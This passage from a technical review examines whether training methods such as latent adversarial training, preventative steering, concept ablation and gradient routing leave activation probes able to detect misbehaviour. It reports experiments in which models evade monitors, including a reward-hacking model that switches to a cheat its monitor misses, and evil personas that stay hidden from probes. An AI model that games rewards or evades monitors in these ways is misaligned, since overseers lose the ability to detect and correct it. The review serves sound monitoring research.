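*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a test on Llama-3-8B. Removing the original model's refusal direction made the original comply with 92.5% of harmful requests and a LAT-trained version comply with 87.5%. A detector built on that direction would therefore still read something the LAT-trained model depends on, though the threshold it needs and its ranking of inputs could have changed.

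The training data may also explain some of the concentration that Abbas and colleagues found. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced much of the refusal direction in a one-billion-parameter model to the opening words of its training refusals. When many refusals start with the same token, they push the activations in similar directions. Labunets measures the variety of these openings by their stable rank, which is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common first token. The stable rank is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with the same token, and 10 if refusals are split equally among ten first tokens.

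The LAT model had extra fine-tuning that the released model didn't, so its refusals may have had less varied openings. The embedding-trained model is a partial control, since it came from the same published code and its next-largest direction didn't grow. A run on the same data without perturbation would separate the effect of the fine-tuning from that of the perturbation.

### Perturbing the detector's own direction

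A developer can build a perturbation from a direction that a detector reads, instead of searching for the worst one. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) remove the refusal direction from the activations of harmful prompts and train the model to refuse anyway. They note that this direction is often a linear predictor of harmfulness, so the model learns to refuse without the signal that a detector based on it would use. They recompute the direction every four training steps, from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, because the activations keep changing.

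The detector's direction shapes what the model learns, even though the detector's score is in neither the loss nor a reward. As in the two-layer network that Fel and colleagues analysed, no gradient flows back along the removed direction, so training doesn't directly raise or lower the detector's reading at that point. Instead, training pushes the model to carry the same information in other directions. The detector could stay accurate for some time while the model comes to rely less on the removed direction.

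Xie and colleagues provide evidence of this reduced reliance. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes a fixed refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, with a probability p that the developer sets. After training Llama-3-8B, they removed the original direction everywhere and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests:

| Probability p during training | Compliance with the original direction removed |
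|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% |

The run with p = 0 used the same data without perturbations, so the perturbations caused the change. Stronger perturbation also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused, from 20% at p = 0 to 28.5% at p = 0.5.

Much of the change in Llama-2-7B's refusal direction after DeepRefusal apparently came from ordinary refusal training rather than the perturbations. Removing the original direction after DeepRefusal had no effect, but removing a direction recomputed from the trained model raised compliance to 36.9%. The model trained on the same data without perturbations showed an even larger gap, with 16.3% compliance after removing the old direction and 80.6% after removing the new one.

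The two papers report different results from recomputing the refusal direction during training. Yu and colleagues found that it worked. With the refusal direction removed, Llama-3-8B complied with 10.4% of harmful requests after their training, compared with 50.8% after ordinary refusal training. Xie and colleagues found recomputed directions very unstable, and a model trained with them still complied 69.3% of the time once the original direction was removed. They also perturbed the model differently, at random layers and tokens, which might explain the different results. A direction that no longer controls refusal may also be a poor basis for a refitted detector.

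LAT might perturb the detector's direction even when the developer doesn't target it. Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length and found that directions from the last few layers were among the most damaging. This is a weak test, because Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, and a random vector with that many entries typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with any given direction. The LAT model that Xie and colleagues tested also still depended heavily on the original direction, which suggests that its training perturbations had mostly pointed elsewhere.

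### Training for an accurate detector

Developers can also train the detector on perturbed activations and leave the model unchanged. This puts no pressure on the model, but the results are mixed. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that repeatedly retraining monitors on activations designed to evade them did not easily make them robust. Training on varied text has worked better, though against more ordinary changes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), deception probes trained on four additional writing styles also worked on styles they hadn't seen. Such a probe may still fail after the developer trains the model again.

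In obfuscated adversarial training, the developer freezes the detector, searches for perturbations that hide harmful content from it, and trains the model so that the detector flags the content anyway. This puts direct pressure on the detector's score, but towards the correct value instead of a low one. *Training against the monitor*, a case study of two small Llama models, found that the weights added by this training wrote strongly along the probes' directions, with cosine similarities of 0.59 to 0.78. The study had no matched control run. The model may have learned to produce a signal for those particular probes. Testing held-out probes would show whether harmful content had become easier to detect more generally.

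### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have frozen probes before LAT and tested them afterwards, or compared them with refitted probes. The closest is in *Representation Noising* (2024), which studies a different defence that pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise. At a setting that made the defence more resistant, new linear probes fitted on 15,000 question-answer pairs were on average only 0.003 less accurate on the defended model than on the original. Another setting removed more of the information. Because the probes were new, these results can't show whether an old probe would have kept working.

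To test LAT itself, a researcher could fit probes at several layers, freeze them, and train copies of the model on the same data in four ways:

- without perturbations
- with random perturbations of a fixed length
- with LAT perturbations of that length
- with the probe's own direction removed

Casper and colleagues used random perturbations as a control for the model's behaviour. In this experiment, the same control would separate the effect of noise from that of an attack. The researcher would then switch the perturbations off and check the frozen probes' thresholds and AUCs, along with held-out and refitted probes.

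The choice of layers matters because the layers after a perturbation can learn to cancel it. Abbas and colleagues perturbed layer 4 and measured layer 14, which leaves room for this. Such cancellation might even make a detector at layer 14 more reliable, but it would not help one at layer 3, which comes before the perturbation.

Positive cases are harder to find for a detector of the model's own misbehaviour, because the model will rarely misbehave if LAT works. Labelled requests and stored harmful answers avoid this problem, but they test only how the model reads text. Tsatsos also recommends comparing every probe with a classifier that uses only the words, since some datasets are easy to classify without activations.

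If later layers stop responding to the probe's direction, the probe can raise false alarms while still separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the AUC can't reveal these false alarms. The researcher would also have to change the activation along that direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

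## Temporary steering: does a vector removed before deployment leave the detector intact?

Preventative steering also perturbs the activations during training, but the developer chooses the perturbation beforehand and doesn't train the model to resist it. To keep a model from learning an "evil" persona from bad training data, the developer adds a steering vector for "evil" to the activations during fine-tuning, then removes it before deployment. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025.

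Temporary steering can distort detector readings although no detector score enters the loss or a reward. The most detailed measurements so far show that it can push a model's "evil" reading below the original model's, even though the trained model gives evil answers and the original gave none.

### Why adding a trait can keep a model from learning it

In preventative steering, fine-tuning replaces the activation h with h + εv, where v is the trait's steering vector. Suppose the training texts are full of cruel advice. The model predicts them badly at first, and one easy way to improve is to shift its activations towards "evil" in general, which also affects its answers to unrelated questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding the vector supplies this shift, so the weights don't have to learn it to fit the data.

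Supporters can point out that temporary steering differs from probe penalties and probe rewards. The vector stays the same whatever the model does, so the model gains nothing by looking less evil to a detector. The method also fits the principle of not fighting gradient descent, because it reduces the pressure to learn the trait instead of blocking one way of learning it.

However, the detector often uses the same vector as the steering, since a developer can also measure how far any activation lies along that vector. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested the "evil" vector as a detector of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that a model can pick up from narrow harmful training data. Two of the classifiers built on it gave false alarms in 8.4% of cases and missed 14.7% and 16.6% of the dangerous ones. If training compensates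 for an added vector, it will shift activations along the same direction that such a detector measures.

### What happened to the behaviour

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 conversations with evil answers, which the same model had written when prompted to be evil. During training, they added the "evil" vector after layer 20 of 28, at every token, and they removed it afterward. Their usual strength was ε = 2, within the range of 1 to 5 that *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) takes from the original work. Another language model rated 200 answers from each trained model for evil, from 0 to 100. They repeated the main measurements for five other traits, and for "evil" on three other models.

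The original model scored 0.0. After training, it scored 91.7 without a defence and 33.3 with steering. Stronger steering lowered the score further, to 2.8 at ε = 9. The vector's direction mattered, because a random vector of the same length left 98% of the undefended score and a sycophancy vector left 95%. When Grant and colleagues trained an already evil model on more evil data, its final score was 61.0 points lower with steering than without.

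They compared steering with inoculation prompting, which puts the trait into the prompt instead of the activations. During training, the developer adds an instruction such as "Show malice in your answers" to each question, then leaves it out once the model is in use. The instruction is meant to account for the evil answers, so that training does less to make the model evil in general. With three such prompts in rotation, the score was 31.6, almost the same as with steering. The two models are useful for studying detectors because they behave similarly, but only one was trained with a vector in its activations.

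In an independent comparison, *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that steering with persona vectors and mixing safety examples into the training data each reduced emergent misalignment by about 95% on average. It still recommends the safety examples, partly because its researchers suspect that these do less harm than imposing an "evil" vector. The researchers left testing this to later work.

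### How the strength of steering sets the push on the reading

Before any fine-tuning, Grant and colleagues measured the cosine between the "evil" vector and the direction in which the gradient would push each token's activation. On the evil texts, the average was 0.0122 without a defence, meaning that training would push activations towards "evil", and −0.0214 with steering, meaning that it would push them away. Steering with a random vector of the same length did not reverse the push. Inoculation prompts brought the average close to zero, at 0.0023.

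The chain rule explains why the reversal happens. Because steering adds εv at every token, a small increase in ε moves every activation by that amount times v. If L is the loss and h_t is the activation at token t, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dε = Σ (∂L/∂h_t)·v

where the sum runs over all tokens. Gradient descent moves activations against ∂L/∂h_t. So if the loss falls as ε increases, the texts call for more "evil" than the activations contain, and training pushes the activations towards v. If the loss rises with ε, the vector has supplied too much, and training pushes them back. The two pushes balance at the strength where the loss is lowest. In the earlier worked example, this was ε = 1/0.6 = 1.67, which explains why a vector of length 2 left the reading below its starting point.

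In Qwen2.5-7B, the loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. At ε = 2, the model predicted the evil texts worse with the "evil" vector than without it (a loss of 3.968, compared with 3.703), and training compensated by lowering the activations along v. Inoculation prompts reduced the loss to 3.358, as expected if the prompts account for the answers.

A developer who wants to leave the detector's reading alone could choose a strength near 0.75, which pushes the reading little in either direction at the start. But the protection there is weak, since even at ε = 1 the trained model scored 63.3 for evil. In this experiment, the strengths that protected the model well also pushed the detector's reading down.

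### The readings after the vector is gone

After training, Grant and colleagues removed the vector and the prompts and ran each model on the same evil texts. They measured how far the layer 20 activations lay along the "evil" direction, compared with the original model's.

| Model | Evil score of its answers | Gradient along "evil" at the start of training | Reading compared with the original model |
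|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | not trained | 0 |
| No defence | 91.7 | 0.0122 | +5.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.6 | 0.0023 | +2.2 |
| Preventative steering | 33.3 | −0.0214 | −7.0 |

The steered model is less evil than the undefended one and has a lower detector reading, so in one sense the reading fell with the behaviour. The activations and the behaviour also fell together when Grant and colleagues compared different strengths of steering.

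However, the steered model's reading was 7.0 lower than the original model's, even though its evil score rose from 0.0 to 33.3. The steered and inoculated models behave almost alike, yet their readings are 9.2 apart and lie on opposite sides of the original. In the worked example, the reading was always 0.6 times the behaviour, so a lower reading meant less of the behaviour. The real model probably either learned part of the trait in a form that the "evil" direction doesn't capture, or became more sensitive to that direction in its later layers. Separate experiments in which Grant and colleagues altered the gradient directly also suggest that the push along v is only part of how steering works.

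Suppose a developer uses this reading to check whether fine-tuning has made a model evil, and flags any model whose reading has risen by at least 2.85, half the undefended model's rise. The check flags the undefended model and narrowly misses the inoculated one. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch the inoculated model too. But no threshold can flag the steered model without also flagging the original, because the steered model's reading is lower than the original's. This would be a serious miss, since about 30% of the steered model's answers scored 50 or more for evil.

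A monitor that checks individual answers might do better, because it only has to separate the model's evil answers from its harmless ones. The published readings are averages over evil texts, so they don't show whether it would. If harmless texts also read 7.0 lower, a new threshold would fix the monitor, but if only evil texts read lower, the monitor has become less reliable at ranking evil answers above harmless ones.

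The steering vector is identical at every token, so the weights can offset it with an equally uniform shift. This gives some reason to expect the milder failure, in which all the scores would fall together. But training used only evil conversations, so the weights could have learned to apply the shift mainly to similar text.

Grant and colleagues report no test of an old probe's detection accuracy in the paper or its appendices, and they didn't fit a new probe. Testing an old probe would need little more than the data they already have, since the steered model gave about 60 evil answers out of 200. If the other 140 served as harmless cases, an AUC of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.03, which is precise enough to reveal a large loss. To test a refitted probe, a researcher could follow *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which tested its new probes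 on 250 held-out examples of each class.

Such a test should also cover detectors for other properties. Steering reversed the gradient along v, but the change along v made up at most about 8% of the total squared change in the gradient. The rest was in other directions, which other probes may read.

The reading may also change if the developer trains the model again. During the steered run, Grant and colleagues repeatedly measured the gradient with the vector switched off. Its cosine with the "evil" direction rose from 0.0122 at the start to 0.0308 at the end. Without the vector, the training texts would therefore still have pushed the model towards "evil", and later training on similar texts without steering would probably raise the reading again. A developer who had already reset the threshold for the steered model would then need to reset it again.

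### Costs and failures

Steering can suppress harmless habits along with the bad one. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, so that a model trained on them would learn both evil and a harmless style. Without a defence, 98.5% of the letters in the trained model's answers were capitals. Steering reduced this to 57.9% at ε = 2 and 11.5% at ε = 3, even though the vector was for "evil" and not for capitals. Inoculation with a single fixed prompt almost eliminated the evil answers, but it also reduced the share of capitals to 2.4%.

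Temporary steering also protects poorly against hallucination. Even at ε = 9, the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0, although steering had strongly reversed the gradient along the hallucination vector. Grant and colleagues didn't publish the trained model's reading on that vector. If it fell as it did for "evil", a detector would register less hallucination than before in a model that hallucinates almost all the time. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the gradient already pointed away from hallucination before steering, so there was nothing to reverse, and steering lowered the score only from 99.2 to 98.5.

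The Qwen3-4B experiments also showed that a steering vector may not represent the trait it is named after. When Grant and colleagues prompted the model to be evil, it refused, and none of its 1,000 answers counted as evil. The vector they computed from those answers separated refusals from ordinary replies, and steering with it gave no protection. They had to use evil text from another model to get a vector that worked. A detector built from the first vector would have detected refusals instead of evil.

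How much of the trait remained depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. Grant and colleagues used the same system prompt for training and testing. When they tested the steered model with Qwen's default system prompt instead, its evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. A developer who tested the steered model only with the default prompt could conclude that it had hardly learned the trait. Tests of a detector also need to include the training prompt, since most of the evil answers the detector has to catch appear with that prompt.

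Steering along one trait can also change the model's other behavior. In *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Andy Arditi applied the method while teaching a model new facts and looked for side effects on harmless data. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, they recommended the method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but they didn't check whether models still refused harmful requests.

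That audit did check this, using vectors for hallucination and sycophancy on three models. With the hallucination vector at full strength, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with one set of harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while its hallucination score stayed at 77.3%. On all three models, steering changed refusal far more than hallucination. Some of this change probably reversed an effect of fine-tuning on the hallucination data, which had itself made the models much more compliant. With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and less consistent, and on Llama-3.1-8B compliance with the same requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run. Still, a developer who steers along one trait should recheck the refusal and harmfulness detectors too, even if general ability looks unchanged.

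### Removing a direction instead of adding one

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite of preventative steering. The developer looks for activation directions that represent unwanted concepts and removes them during fine-tuning, using the subtraction h − d(d·h). The later layers have to learn the task without those concepts. After training, the developer stops removing the directions, so the finished model runs normally.

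Casademunt and colleagues tried this on insecure code, a standard cause of emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on programs with security holes can start to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The method reduced these answers about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B, according to the summary in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026).

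*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) objects that these are the only two models tested, and that the method requires a sparse autoencoder and human interpretation of its features for every new model. The method doesn't seem to need a sparse autoencoder, since the tenfold reduction used principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions along which data vary most.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested a simpler version, in which they removed a single direction in the later layers while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The direction was the average activation for misaligned answers minus the average for aligned ones. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code nearly as often as the random control did, so it had learned the narrow task.

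In a second experiment, they subtracted a misalignment direction during training instead of removing it, and got the opposite result. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while steering it away from misalignment. The share of misaligned answers rose in all three training runs, from about 24% to about 50%, while random vectors left it the same or lower. The chain rule predicts this, because subtracting the vector is the same as choosing a negative ε. The activations then contain less of the trait than is needed to produce the training texts, so training pushes the model harder towards it. The effect of that extra push remains in the model after the developer removes the negative vector.

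Drake and Eberstadt conclude that working against a direction helps when the bad persona is only a shortcut to some hidden task, as with insecure code, and can backfire when the texts are openly harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead emphasizes that removing a direction only sets that part of the activation to zero, while subtracting a vector can make it large and negative. In support, it cites a test by Drake and Eberstadt in which removing the direction from a medical-advice model cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. But they removed it from the finished model, so the test doesn't show what removal would have done during training.

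Ablation seems to affect a detector that reads the removed direction less than strong steering does, because training doesn't directly push on the reading at the layer where the developer removes the direction. The greater risk is that the detector misses whatever the model learned without using that direction. Drake and Eberstadt's 1.6% amounts to about 13 misaligned answers in a sample of 800, too few for a reliable AUC. A researcher would need to sample several thousand answers to find out whether the old direction still distinguishes the misaligned ones.

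Even before any ablation, a single direction may capture only part of misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt computed misalignment directions from four kinds of harmful training data. After they corrected for the uneven spread of the activations, the two most similar directions, from code and medical advice, had a cosine of only 0.27. Directions from repeated runs on the same code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. A detector fitted on one kind of misaligned model could therefore miss another, and removing its direction during training would leave the other directions available.

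Inoculation prompting did better than ablation in the same insecure-code setting. Drake and Eberstadt described the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise during training, and misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%. The model's reading along the misalignment direction also stayed close to the original model's, which matched its behaviour. This result comes from one training run, and because the model gave no misaligned answers, there were no positive cases on which to test the detector.

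## Gradient masking: does blocking part of the gradient protect a detector or blind it?

Gradient masking changes the gradient directly, whereas steering during training changes the activations and lets the gradient adjust to them. Masking takes two forms, which affect detectors differently. The first edits the gradient along a direction in activation space, which may be the direction a detector reads. The second limits which weights each training example can change.

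### Editing the gradient along a direction

Grant and colleagues tried the first technique with their "evil" vector, without adding the vector to any activations. Let g be the direction in which gradient descent would push the activation at one token, and let v be the "evil" vector scaled to length 1. The number s = v·g is then the strength of the push towards "evil". During backpropagation, they replaced g in one of three ways:

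- **Removal:** g − s·v, which leaves no push along v.
- **Forcing away from the trait:** g − s·v − |s|·v, which always pushes against v.
- **Forcing towards the trait:** g − s·v + |s|·v, which always pushes along v.

They made the edit at every token and after each of the model's 28 layers, for one pass over the training data (147 steps). The table gives the trained models' scores for evil, from 0 to 100.

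| Training data and defence | Gradient unedited | Component removed | Forced away | Forced towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, no defence | 90.0 | 89.6 | 0.5 | 96.1 |
| Evil, preventative steering | 23.6 | 43.2 | 0.4 | 91.5 |
| Evil, inoculation prompting | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 90.7 |
| Harmless, no defence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Without a defence, removing the component along the measured direction made almost no difference to how well the model learned the trait. Forcing the component away from the trait nearly prevented the model from learning it, and forcing it towards the trait produced an evil model from harmless data. The same edits along a random direction left the undefended score between 90.2 and 91.8, so the "evil" direction does matter. But removing the component only stops the training texts from pushing directly along that direction, while forcing it away adds a push in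 the opposite direction.

The forced runs also made the model less coherent. On a 0–100 scale for coherence, the undefended model scored 89.4 with an unedited gradient, 81.8 when forced away from the trait and 31.0 when forced towards it. Forcing it away from the trait for three passes instead of one reduced coherence to 0.0.

The damage builds up because the edit stops opposite pushes from cancelling. If s is 0.3 at one token and −0.2 at another, ordinary training has a net push of 0.1 towards the trait. Forcing away changes these values to −0.3 and −0.2, a net push of −0.5, and the next step does the same. The push from preventative steering fades once the activations have compensated for the vector, but the push from forcing never fades, so Grant and colleagues use forcing only to show which way the component acts.

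### What a detector would read after the edit

Forcing away has much the same effect on a detector as a loss penalty, although the loss contains no score. Both push the activations against the direction the detector reads. In the three-pass run, the average reading at layer 20 fell from −22.8 to −859.8. A detector built on the vector would have found no evil in this model. That would have been correct, but only because the model no longer wrote meaningful text.

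Removal is the more interesting case for detectors, but Grant and colleagues apparently didn't publish a detector reading for it. Two explanations fit the score of 89.6. The model may have learned the trait along directions that the detector doesn't read, as in the worked example, where masking produced full behaviour and a reading of zero. The detector would then miss the trait. Or pushes in other directions may have also moved the activations along v, in which case the detector would still work.

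A researcher could check whether the edit blocked the direction it targeted by comparing the detector's readings on the same evil texts in the defended model and the undefended one-pass model. If the reading rose by a similar amount in both, the edit would have failed to block even that direction. If it didn't rise in the defended model, an almost fully evil model would look harmless to the detector.

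Goodfire expects the first outcome because it thinks the model responds to such edits, as in the pirate-speech example, by finding another way to express the concept. The score of 89.6 shows that the edit failed within 147 steps, but without a reading it doesn't show that the model found another way. The evidence also isn't fully independent, since two of the four researchers behind the experiment, Satchel Grant and Tom McGrath, work at Goodfire.

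### Giving the unwanted behaviour its own weights

Instead of preventing the model from learning something, a developer can choose where the model learns it. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced this technique, gradient routing, in 2024. In the version that *Gradient Routing* uses to remove knowledge, it has three steps:

1. **Expand.** The developer adds new neurons to some of the model's layers.
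2. **Route.** Every example runs through the whole network as usual. If an example has a label marking it as unwanted, the update in those layers changes only the new neurons. Other examples update everything.
3. **Ablate.** The developer deletes the new neurons, and then fine-tunes the model briefly to repair any damage.

For a single weight θ, the updated value is θ − η·m·∂L/∂θ, where η is the step size and the mask m is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 otherwise. The mask doesn't change the loss, so the model can still learn everything in the training text. This avoids Goodfire's objection, and Goodfire lists gradient routing among the methods that inspired its own.

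Routing is useful when some unwanted examples lack labels, because if all of them had labels, the developer could simply delete them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trait's strength is r + f, where r comes from the weights the developer will keep and f from the weights they will delete. Half of the examples that show the trait have labels, and training ends when r + f = 1. Labelled examples push only f, while unlabelled ones push r and f equally, so f grows twice as much as r, and training ends at f = 2/3 and r = 1/3. Deleting the weights behind f then leaves a third of the trait. Filtering out the labelled examples instead would leave all of it, because the unlabelled half is enough for the model to learn the full trait.

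Real networks may do better than this because of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled examples create useful features in the new neurons. When an unlabelled example of the same kind arrives, those features already help to predict it, so the remaining weights have less to learn. In a model with 28 million parameters, routing removed knowledge of stories about forests better than filtering did whenever some of the labels were missing. But performance on other stories was worse, and it fell further as more data was routed.

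Cloud and colleagues suggest that routing could also let a developer monitor when a model uses a capability, by watching the part of the network that contains it. They trained a language model so that, in layers 6 to 18, predictions of the word "California" could send gradients through only one entry of the activation. Afterwards, that entry was also associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related words that they hadn't routed.

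If routing confines information to one part of a network, a detector that reads another part would lose its signal. Cloud and colleagues routed handwritten digits 0–4 to one half of a 32-number code and 5–9 to the other, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It reconstructed 5–9 but produced nearly the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4. Training a new decoder resembles the refitted-probe check, and the result shows that routing can remove information from one part of a network while the whole network still uses it.

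### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version with Anthropic, called selective gradient masking. They set aside a few attention heads and neurons in every layer and treat three kinds of data differently:

- Examples labelled as unwanted update only the weights that the developer will later delete.
- Examples labelled as safe run with those weights switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
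- Unlabelled examples run and update normally.

The earlier language-model experiments masked gradients at activations, which also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers. Selective gradient masking computes the full gradient, then sets it to zero for the protected weights.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training included 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage stayed at or below about 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, though they tested only models of 8 to 64 million parameters.

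They also measured how strongly test examples would update each group of weights without masking. Spanish examples mostly updated the weights set aside for Spanish, which is direct evidence of absorption.

A second experiment used labels from a real classifier to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After masking, relearning biology took 350 fine-tuning steps, as many as after strict data filtering. It took 50 steps after a standard method for removing knowledge from a trained model. Masking made training about 5% to 6% less efficient.

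Larger models give similar results. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with a removable module for each sensitive subject. When half of the labels were missing, their method removed knowledge better than filtering did. But they leave open what happens when the labelling errors aren't random, and a detector's errors usually aren't. For example, a probe might miss most lies that are vaguely worded.

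### Routing in reinforcement learning

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested monitors with systematic blind spots. They froze a language model and added two small sets of new neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to delete after training. The model wrote its answers with both sets switched on. If a monitor flagged an answer as cheating, only the set to be deleted learned from it. Otherwise both sets learned.

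In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model returns both its solution and the code that tests it. The monitor caught only one way of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped doing this. Instead, in about 26% of its answers, it deleted the rule that each number be used once, so a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

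With routing, the full model cheated in up to 38% of its answers, using the method that the monitor could see. After Ward and colleagues deleted the second set, the model cheated in 1.6% of its answers, compared with 4.7% before training, and it solved roughly 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than the starting model. When they deleted one set without having routed anything, the model still cheated in about 22% of its answers.

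In the puzzle experiment, the model was already earning the reward with a cheat the monitor could see, so there was little pressure to find another, and it produced hardly any cheats that the monitor missed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that routing removes undetected cheats. Six simpler tasks with a very small model provide better evidence, because in some of them the model used undetected cheats throughout training. Routing still left less cheating than penalties or filtering did, although performance on the intended task was often worse than with a penalty.

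The result depends on which cheats the monitor can detect. In one task, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "indeed" or "actually" to its answers to sums. When Ward and colleagues swapped the words the monitor could and couldn't detect, the routed model cheated about 60% of the time. They report that the same swap did little harm in two other tasks, where the monitor could still detect a substantial share of the cheating.

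Randomly missing labels did less damage. On the same six tasks, Ward and colleagues reduced the share of detectable cheats that the monitor flagged from 100% to 10%. Routing left less cheating than a penalty at every level, and even at 10% it often left much less than ordinary training. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and a random fifth of those were labeled. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. This was a single training run, and without the instruction, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks.

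### How pressure can return through a mask

Ward and colleagues never let the monitor change the reward for an answer to the main task, but a mask can still favour undetected cheats. If an unflagged cheat updates both sets of neurons and an equally rewarded flagged cheat updates only one, the flagged cheat becomes more common at about half the speed. The model would then drift towards cheats that the monitor misses, as it would under a penalty for flagged answers. Ward and colleagues therefore double the update from flagged answers. They also had to change the optimiser, the algorithm that sets the size of each step, because it would otherwise have cancelled the doubling.

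The correction isn't exact, and the six simpler tasks had another source of pressure. In those tasks, a fifth of the answers came from the model with the second set switched off, and Ward and colleagues penalised the answers the monitor flagged to keep that version working well. They point out that this exposes the model to the monitor's output much less than an ordinary penalty does. The puzzle experiment avoided the problem by using separate programming exercises with no opportunity to cheat.

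### When a probe supplies the labels

None of these routing experiments used an activation detector to choose the labels. A probe could choose them, since routing needs only a yes or no for each example. No gradient would then pass through the probe, and with the doubling in place, the model would gain little reward by evading it. But false alarms would send useful learning into weights that the developer will delete.

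A small experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model suggests that simple activation directions may not be accurate enough. It used steering vectors to separate cheating from honest programs. The best vector built without labels from the model's training runs reached 0.45 on a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. An unrelated vector contrasting vampires with werewolves reached 0.37, and even vectors fitted on the correct labels reached only 0.69. An earlier version of the experiment seemed to work perfectly, but its cheating and honest programs came from different sources, and the vampire vector worked just as well.

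If a better probe supplied the labels, the kept weights would learn nothing from flagged misbehaviour, so any misbehaviour they did learn would come mostly from examples the probe missed. After the deletion, the probe would therefore flag very little whether or not a problem remained. Absorption reduces the misbehaviour that remains, but only a different detector or an inspection of the text could show how much is left. The developer would also have to check for ordinary drift, since the kept weights have changed too.

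One advantage of routing for such a check is that the full model still misbehaves often, so a developer can use it to produce fresh positive cases before deleting anything. If a probe fails on these cases, the training has probably degraded it. Even if it succeeds, it might still fail on the final model, where the deleted neurons no longer contribute to the activations it reads.

### Confining the detector's reward

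Cloud proposed another use of routing in reply to Byrnes's idea that a detector's reward should train a system's desires but not its beliefs. The probe's score would enter the reward, but the update would change only the weights responsible for desires. Cloud said it isn't clear that such weights exist, or how to create them without making the model less capable. He also asked whether the method would still optimise against the detector, only less directly.

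Finding the relevant weights in a finished model would be difficult. *Gradient Routing* notes that researchers have had only modest success identifying which part of a network performs a given task, and that models often relearn a concept quickly after someone prunes the weights that seemed to contain it. *Learn to be Unlearned* calls the underlying problem entanglement, because a model spreads information about one example over many weights and uses each weight for many examples. Anthropic warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

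Building the separation in from the start is more promising, but routing needs labelled examples. A developer can label a text as Spanish or an answer as cheating, but no one has a comparable way to label what a training example teaches a model to want separately from what it teaches the model to believe.

A cruder division is by layer, and it needs no labels. For a given text, the activations at layer 20 depend only on the weights up to layer 20. A developer could therefore put a probe there and let its reward update only the later layers. If nothing else changed the earlier layers, a frozen probe would give every text exactly the same score as before training. Prasad and colleagues get the same guarantee from a frozen copy, but that requires running a second model.

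The guarantee doesn't cover what the later layers learn to do. They could turn a harmless-looking activation at layer 20 into a deceptive sentence, and the probe could detect the deception only as the model read back its own words. Reinforcement learning would still favour whichever deceptive sentences the probe scored as honest.

Pressure could also reach the earlier layers through the rest of the training. Suppose the task reward updates every layer while the probe's reward updates only the later ones. The probe's reward makes detectable lies rarer, so the probe misses a larger share of the remaining successful lies. The task reward then reinforces those lies throughout the network, including in the layers the probe reads. Freezing the earlier layers against both rewards would prevent this, but the model would then have to learn the whole task with its later layers.

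## Data selection: does choosing examples with a detector put pressure on it?

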